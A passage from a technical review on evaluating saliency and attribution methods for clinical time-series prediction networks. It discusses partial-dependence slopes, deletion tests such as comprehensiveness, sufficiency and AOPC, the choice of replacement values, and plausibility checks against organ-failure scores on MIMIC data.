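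A map of partial-dependence slopes measures sensitivity, so even accurate slopes cannot explain why one patient's risk is high. GradSHAP contributions address that question, but if the same patients serve as both subjects and references, each covariate's contributions cancel exactly across the group. This happens because swapping the subject and the reference reverses the sign of a contribution but not its size. An average map with signs would therefore be blank. Taking absolute values before averaging would avoid this but lose the direction of each effect.

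### What the tests imply for partial-dependence slopes

Neither study calculated partial-dependence slopes. The survival results should still apply to these slopes on similar data, because a partial-dependence slope is an average gradient over recombined records. Langbein and colleagues drew their covariates independently, so recombining two people's values gives a record as realistic as any other. If the gradients have the right sign for such records, the slope does too.

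The simulated data differ from patients' repeated measurements because each covariate is measured only once. The paper does not discuss correlated covariates, and its only related warning is that the explanations do not show causation. It leaves covariates that change over time to networks and explanation methods designed for them.

The 2020 benchmark has repeated measurements, but its planted boxes would be a poor test of partial-dependence slopes because the signal appears in hundreds of cells at once. With independent noise, the best classifier's log-odds for the middle box are twice the sum of at least 875 cells, typically about ±1,750. Raising one cell by 1 changes the log-odds by only 2, which has no visible effect on the probability. Nearly every planted cell would therefore have a slope of zero, even for a network that used them all.

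In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), explanations from related methods became less accurate as the inputs became more correlated. LIME fits a simple model around one record, and its score fell by up to about 90% when the correlation reached 0.99.

To find the reason, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, generated datasets of artificial sea surface temperature maps, with stronger correlation between neighbouring grid cells in each successive dataset. The target was a known function of the cells. They trained several networks on each dataset and compared the explanations with the known answer. Strong correlation could make the explanations vary much more from one network to another. They attribute this mainly to the networks learning very different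 functions with similar accuracy, as in the two-visit example.

Scoring blocks of neighbouring cells together substantially reduced the variation and brought the explanations closer to the known answer. Krell and colleagues also propose treating disagreement between retrained networks as a warning sign when the answer is unknown. In a clinical map, a block could be a covariate's three oldest visits. A single slope for that block would probably be more stable than three separate slopes, and it could still have the opposite sign from the latest visit's slope.

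Integrated Gradients may be less affected than partial dependence by records that no patient could have, because it uses only records on the straight line between a reference and a real patient. In the two-visit example, if neither the reference nor the patient has improved enough to activate the extra term, no record on that line activates it. But Integrated Gradients would do no better than partial dependence when the weights are undetermined.

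### An experiment on level and change

The most useful test of the MATCH-Net map would use data in which the risk is known to depend on either the level of a score or its recent change. Existing studies cover parts of this test. *Learning Temporal Saliency for Time Series Forecasting with Cross-Scale Attention* (2025) uses eight synthetic datasets whose target depends on current and earlier values. Four of them give more weight to recent values and four to the oldest. Nguyen and Guilloux's simulation makes the risk depend on changes, but their importance scores have no sign. No published study seems to have tested partial-dependence slopes on data that combine a known rule for the risk with correlated visits and carried-forward values.

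Suppose each simulated patient has five half-yearly scores, x₁ to x₅, in standard deviations from the average, with higher values being worse. Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.95, and scores a year apart have a correlation of 0.90. Two rules could then set the log-odds of a diagnosis:

level rule: log-odds = −4.4 + x₅

change rule: log-odds = −4.4 + 2.26 × (x₅ − x₃)

The factor of 2.26 makes up for the small spread of changes over a year. Under both rules the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, so about 2% of windows are positive, as in the MATCH-Net data, and the best possible accuracy is the same. If the slopes are calculated on the log-odds, a correct map has these values:

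| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Change rule | 0 | 0 | −2.26 | 0 | +2.26 |

The experiment could start with complete records, delete 30% or 45% of the scores (roughly the range in the MATCH-Net data), and carry earlier values forward. With 45% missing at random, the last three scores would be identical in about 20% of windows. The rule should use the filled-in values, with the factor adjusted to keep the spread of the log-odds at 1. If it used the original scores, the best network would have to estimate the deleted ones, and its correct map would no longer be known.

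Before training any network, an experimenter could test the saliency method on one built by hand to follow the rule exactly. Because this network is not trained, any errors in the slopes would come from the method. The experimenter could also make the network respond oddly to records that no patient has, much as Zhang and colleagues make their colour-counting network unpredictable for colours outside its design.

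The next step is to train a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron on each rule, with and without a penalty on large weights, using 20 random seeds for each combination. With three levels of missing data, this makes 480 training runs, which is manageable for small networks. Each trained network should also predict the risk for new patients whose x₃ has been changed to another realistic value. If its predictions differ from the rule's, the network has not learned the rule, and its map should not be scored against the table above.

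The most informative result would be how often the cell for x₃ is negative under each rule. Suppose this early cell is negative in 18 of 20 convolutional networks trained on the change rule and in 1 of 20 trained on the level rule. A negative value would then multiply the odds that a network had learned from change rather than level by 18. If the counts were 18 and 12, a negative value would multiply those odds by only 1.5, and the negative cells in the MATCH-Net map would be weak evidence that the network responds to decline.

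## Deletion tests on hospital records

A deletion test can assess a saliency map on hospital data, where there is no known correct map to compare it with. The researcher deletes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the network's prediction changes. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* states the underlying assumption that altering important time points should change the prediction a lot, while altering irrelevant ones should change it very little.

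### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the perturbation curve

Two measures are standard, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits their names to DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the researcher deletes the top-ranked inputs. Sufficiency is the fall when the researcher keeps only those inputs and deletes everything else:

comprehensiveness(q) = F(x) − F(x without its top q%)

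sufficiency(q) = F(x) − F(only the top q% of x)

Here F is the prediction and x is the patient's record. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose a network gives an intensive-care patient a 70% risk of death, and an explanation ranks the patient's readings:

| Share of readings | Risk without the top-ranked readings | Comprehensiveness | Risk with only the top-ranked readings | Sufficiency |
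|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 0.06 | 52% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 58% | 0.12 | 61% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.18 | 67% | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.12 | | 0.10 |

The average comprehensiveness, 0.12, is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The curve plots the prediction against the share of inputs deleted. It falls from 70%, and AOPC is the average gap between 70% and the curve.

Most patients have a low predicted risk, which can hardly fall further when readings are deleted. PyHealth, an open-source library for clinical prediction, therefore tracks the probability of the predicted class. For a patient predicted to survive, it tracks the probability of survival and reverses the signs of the explanation, so that the readings that most favour survival are deleted first.

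### Six methods on three prediction tasks

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran deletion tests on MIMIC-IV, the successor to the MIMIC-III intensive-care records. They trained three networks on each of three tasks, making nine pairs. The tasks were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The networks were a recurrent network called StageNet, a transformer, and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet. Attention lets a network weigh the parts of a record against one another.

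The tests compared six explanation methods with a random ranking, on about 1,000 samples per task. Three of the methods have not been described yet. DeepLIFT passes differences from a reference input back through the network in a single pass. GIM adjusts gradients to suit transformers. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies a network's attention weights by their gradients, so it works only on the six pairs with an attention layer.

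Each method's score for a pair is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), which would be 0.12 × 0.90 = 0.108 for the invented patient. The table counts the pairs in which one method outscored another:

| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 | |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
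| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

A method no better than random would win at least six of nine independent comparisons about a quarter of the time, so these results are little evidence that DeepLIFT or LIME is better than random. The chance of such a method winning all nine is only one in 512, though the comparisons here share patients and networks and so are not fully independent. The lead of gradient-weighted attention over Integrated Gradients is also uncertain, because if the two were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time.

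DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking three times, all on networks with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect the cause is self-repair, in which other parts of the network compensate when one part changes. LIME used only 200 altered samples to explain each prediction and might have done better with more.

Gradient-weighted attention did worst on the transformer that predicted length of stay. Fan and colleagues attribute this to poor training, since that network was right only 24% of the time, compared with 58 to 59% for the other two. This reason is weaker than it seems, because a faithful explanation method should work as well on an inaccurate network as on an accurate one, unless the inaccurate network's predictions barely depend on its inputs.

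The methods differ more clearly in running time. Explaining the mortality predictions for all 137,778 patients would take an estimated 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated Gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients. Fan and colleagues suggest adding attention layers to recurrent networks to make them easier to explain. Doing so changed StageNet's AUPRC only slightly, from 0.687 to 0.696 for mortality and from 0.079 to 0.078 for ketoacidosis.

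The paper does not specify what replaced deleted inputs. The researchers released their code through PyHealth, which uses zero by default but can use the average or added noise instead. Zero is a reasonable replacement for a covariate rescaled to an average of zero, but not for a blood pressure in its original units, where zero would mean the patient was dead.

### What replaces a deleted reading

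The choice of replacement can decide which method wins. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, repeated their tests with three replacements:

- Nearest reading: the same patient's closest reading of the same variable in time. This is their main test.
- Median: the variable's median in the training data.
- Removal: nothing. The reading disappears, as if nobody had taken it.

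The tests used the first 48 hours of 28,626 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV, with up to 135 variables. The two collections come from one hospital and share some patients. The tasks were to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. The five networks were a transformer that sorts each value into a bin (the discrete transformer), the same transformer with pretraining, and three published designs called HyMaTE, BAT and STraTS.

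When each deleted value was replaced with the nearest reading, Integrated Gradients had an AOPC of 0.031 to 0.067, depending on the network, compared with 0.002 to 0.007 for random rankings. Ismail and colleagues' two-step rescaling, which scores time steps and covariates separately, did slightly better than plain Integrated Gradients on all five networks, with the largest gain on HyMaTE (from 0.049 to 0.062). The improvement was more consistent than on synthetic data, but the study did not retrain the networks to see whether such small differences would recur.

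These scores are for the discrete transformer, averaged over tasks and datasets. DynaMask searches for the readings whose deletion changes a prediction most. WinIT measures how the prediction changes when a variable's readings disappear over a stretch of time. The concept dictionary is Yeo and colleagues' new method.

| Method | Nearest reading | Median | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept dictionary | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.197 |
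| Two-step rescaling | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.112 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.191 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| DynaMask | 0.019 | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.006 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first when the test replaces deleted readings with the median, and raw attention weights score almost as high as the top method when the test removes the readings entirely. The paper's main result also changes with the deletion method. The concept dictionary scores highest on four of the five networks when the nearest reading is used as the replacement, on two when readings are removed, and on only one when the median is used, where it leads by 0.001.

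Part of the reason is that each replacement suits some methods. Yeo and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with the median as its reference value, so its scores estimate how much each reading contributes by differing from the median, which is what replacing readings with the median tests. Removing a reading also deletes the record that it was taken, and Che and colleagues found that in intensive care this record can itself predict death. An explanation that picks up the network's response to testing patterns gets credit for doing so under removal, but little under the other two replacements.

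Under the two-visit formula from an earlier section, risk = 0.10 − 0.03 × (earlier score) + 0.05 × (later score), a patient who scores 2 at both visits has a risk of 14%. Replacing the later score with the nearest reading, which is also 2, leaves the risk unchanged. Replacing it with the median, 0, cuts the risk to 4%. The later score has the largest weight in the formula, yet its comprehensiveness is 0 with the first replacement and 0.10 with the second.

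Neither answer is wrong, because the two replacements test different things. Replacing a measurement with the nearest reading tests whether it adds anything to its neighbours, so a reading that has been high for two days may appear to have no effect. Replacing it with the median tests whether its level matters, but creates a patient who improved by two standard deviations between visits, which hardly ever happens in that example. If the formula also contains the earlier section's extra term for large improvements, with g = 0.2, the altered record has a risk of 24%. Deleting a bad score would then raise the risk by 10 percentage points, giving a comprehensiveness of −0.10.

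Yeo and colleagues prefer the nearest reading because it gives the most realistic records, which is a good reason, especially for networks that extrapolate badly. But when a study reports only one replacement, readers can't tell how far the ranking of methods depends on that choice. Researchers who work with images have the same problem, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two replacements and measures how much the choice alters the scores. It also studies the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class, which measures something slightly different from the average fall in probability.

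### Faithfulness measured against plausibility

Yeo and colleagues also measured plausibility, which allows a direct comparison with faithfulness. They used SOFA, a standard score for the failure of six organ systems, to mark each reading as a sign of organ failure or not. A creatinine above 1.2 mg/dL, for example, counts as a sign of kidney failure. They then calculated the chance that an explanation ranks a reading with organ failure above one without it. A random ranking gets about 0.5. On STraTS the results were:

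| Method | AOPC, nearest reading | Agreement with organ failure |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.032 | 0.621 |
| Two-step rescaling | 0.071 | 0.595 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.067 | 0.577 |
| Attention weights | 0.016 | 0.551 |
| DynaMask | 0.034 | 0.494 |
| Random | 0.007 | 0.502 |

WinIT's explanations agree best with organ failure, but deleting the readings that Integrated Gradients picks moves the predictions twice as far as deleting WinIT's. DynaMask's explanations agree with organ failure no better than chance, yet its AOPC may be the highest on this network. The table lists it as 0.034, but the paper's detailed results for the six combinations of task and dataset average about 0.09. With removal, DynaMask scores 0.252, far ahead of the other methods.

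Plausibility is of some use as a guide. Over the nine methods in the study's full tables, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.7 on the discrete transformer but only about 0.3 on STraTS. Someone who chose the method with the most medically plausible maps would do fairly well on the first network and poorly on the second, and would have no way of knowing which network was which.

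Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that the organ-failure measure is crude. It also penalizes some explanations that are probably right. A network may predict that a patient will survive because the patient's readings are normal, and a faithful explanation should then rank those readings highly.

The choice of layer in the study shows how faithfulness and plausibility can conflict. The concept dictionary reads the activations of a single layer, and for the pretrained transformer it mattered a great deal which one. On the MIMIC-III mortality task, one layer gave an AOPC of 0.216. Yeo and colleagues used another, which gave 0.091, because plausibility at the higher-scoring layer was close to random on several tasks. This made their method look less faithful than it could have, so the choice was hardly self-serving. But if the aim is to show what the network computes, Jacovi and Goldberg's argument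 suggests keeping the higher-scoring layer, despite its odd-looking explanations.

An earlier study in Australian hospitals, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), tested the plausibility of explanations for models that predict whether a ward patient will trigger a deterioration alert. The hospital's system records which vital sign set off each alert, so the researchers could check whether it matched the explanation's top input. The two matched in 47 to 80% of cases, depending on the comparison. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they might offer useful insights and help developers find faults in a model.

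The preprint of this work, *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2023), gives separate figures. Shapley values matched 48% of the time on boosted decision trees and 69% on a neural network. Deep Taylor Decomposition, which divides each unit's output among its inputs, matched 73% of the time. Many of the misses were explanations that named an administrative input, chiefly the patient's length of stay. Without those cases, all three matched 75 to 80% of the time.

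The cause of an alert is a fact about the patient, though, while the explanation is supposed to describe the model. If boosted trees rely heavily on length of stay, an explanation that ranks it first is faithful but counts as a failure on this benchmark. The low match is a good reason for doctors not to treat the top input as the coming problem, but much weaker evidence that the explanations misdescribe the models.

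The other test, of consistency, measured how often the methods agreed on the most important inputs. On the alert data, they agreed on the top input for 84% of patients, but on the top two for only 20%. On a second dataset, about children's readmissions, the figures were 55% and less than 1%. Some of this disagreement must come from differences between the models, since the comparison included both boosted trees and neural networks.

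### A dictionary of clinical patterns

Yeo and colleagues propose using a sparse autoencoder rather than scoring cells one at a time. This second network learns to rebuild the first network's internal activations from a limited set of patterns. It uses the same 1,280 patterns for every patient, and each pattern involves up to three main variables and up to four time periods. One pattern combines rising creatinine and urea with falling urine output, and a language model labelled it as acute kidney injury. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 such labels, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5.

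Another component, the selector, picks the patterns behind each prediction. It is trained to choose patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and weaken it when dropped. This is close to what a deletion test measures, so some of the method's high score could come from the selector's training. To check this, Yeo and colleagues trained the same kind of selector on the raw activations, without a dictionary. It scored only 0.038 on a task where the full method scored 0.149, so the selector's training alone does not explain the result.

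The exception is STraTS, where the dictionary's AOPC is 0.016, against 0.067 for Integrated Gradients. STraTS averages each layer's output with its input, and Yeo and colleagues think this blurs the differences between variables that their method needs. When they replaced the averaging with a more common step and retrained the network, the dictionary's AOPC rose from 0.015 to 0.044 on the task they used for this check, just below the 0.048 for Integrated Gradients. A hospital that already uses a network like STraTS would have to modify and retrain it to benefit.

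The dictionary's explanations also get much of their persuasiveness from the labels. When a language model compared written explanations on their use of clinical concepts, it chose the dictionary's over Integrated Gradients' by 33 to 15. Without the labels, the result was 24 to 23.

### What a high deletion score means

A deletion test measures the network's response directly, which a comparison with medical knowledge cannot do. The test is most convincing when a method fails it. If deleting the readings that LIME ranks highest changes a prediction no more than deleting random ones, LIME has not identified the readings the network depends on in that test.

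Success is harder to interpret, because beating a random ranking is easy. A ranking that ignores the network and puts the readings furthest from the median first would probably do so on almost any network, because replacing those readings with the median changes the record more than replacing random ones does. This ranking would be a useful control, but neither 2026 study includes it.

The best possible score is also unknown. On STraTS, Integrated Gradients scores 0.095 with removal, about ten times the random score of 0.009. DynaMask, which searches for influential readings directly, scores 0.252. This higher score shows that Integrated Gradients missed a lot, but it does not prove that DynaMask gives better explanations, because DynaMask optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

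Correlated cells cause a different problem, because one may still supply the information deleted from another. Suppose a network predicts a higher risk if either of two lactate readings, taken an hour apart, is high. If both are high, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, even though the network responds to both. A map that correctly marks both readings therefore gets no credit until the test deletes both.

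The sufficiency scores suggest that this matters in practice. For the discrete transformer and deaths in MIMIC-III, deleting the top tenth of readings by Integrated Gradients lowered the prediction by 0.057, while deleting a random tenth had no measurable effect, so Integrated Gradients did clearly better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only its top tenth lowered the prediction by 0.164, compared with 0.056 for keeping a random tenth. On the mortality task, Integrated Gradients did worse than random on sufficiency in seven of the ten combinations of network and dataset, and tied in one. A random tenth probably includes readings of many variables, from which the nearest-reading rule can rebuild much of the record, whereas the top tenth may be concentrated in a few variables.

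A deletion score is also a weak test of whether a map correctly shows which readings raise the risk and which lower it. Yeo and colleagues rank readings by the size of their Integrated Gradients scores and ignore the sign, so they delete both kinds together, and a map with every sign reversed would get the same result.

### Testing a map of partial-dependence slopes

Neither 2026 study tests partial-dependence slopes, and the deletion tests would need some changes to do so, because they score the explanation of one prediction at a time and a slope map gives every patient the same numbers.

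The simplest adaptation is to rank MATCH-Net's 110 cells once by the size of their slopes, delete the same top cells from each test patient's window, and average the changes in prediction. A fair comparison would use other shared rankings, such as one based on the average size of the Integrated Gradients scores in each cell. Methods that make a new ranking for each patient have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness, because no single ranking suits both a patient with a failing memory and one with a shrinking hippocampus.

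A steep slope still has no effect on a patient whose value equals the replacement. A better score for an individual patient is therefore

predicted contribution = slope × (patient's value − replacement value)

For the patient who scores 2 at both visits, with 0 as the replacement, this gives −6 percentage points for the earlier score and +10 for the later one. The sum, +4, is the difference between this patient's risk of 14% and the average patient's 10%. The ranking now varies between patients, even though the slopes are the same for all of them. If the partial dependence is curved, the product should be replaced by the difference between the curve's heights at the patient's score and at the replacement.

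The contributions also allow a stricter test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes evaluation in general as comparing the observed change in the model's output with the change the explanation predicts. For each cell, the researcher could plot the observed change against the predicted change for all test patients. The plot would keep the signs of the changes, so it could confirm or refute the negative early cells in the MATCH-Net map.

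MATCH-Net even offers a natural way to delete a measurement. The researcher marks it as missing in the mask and fills the gap with a copied value, as in the training data. Suppose the researcher deletes the earlier of two scores in this way and copies the later one back into its place:

| Patient | Scores before and after | Risk if the formula responds to decline | Risk if it uses only the later score |
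|---|---|---|---|
| Got worse | 0, 2 → 2, 2 | 20% → 14% | 14% → 14% |
| Stable | 2, 2 → 2, 2 | 14% → 14% | 14% → 14% |

The third column uses the two-visit formula, and the fourth uses 0.10 + 0.02 × (later score). The deletion hides the good early score of the patient who got worse, so only a network that responds to decline should lower its prediction for that patient. In a real network, the change to the mask may also move the prediction. Only the mask changes for the stable patients, so the researcher can measure this effect in them and subtract it.

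Because most of MATCH-Net's predicted risks are close to zero, researchers should measure changes in log-odds and report results separately for patients at moderate risk.
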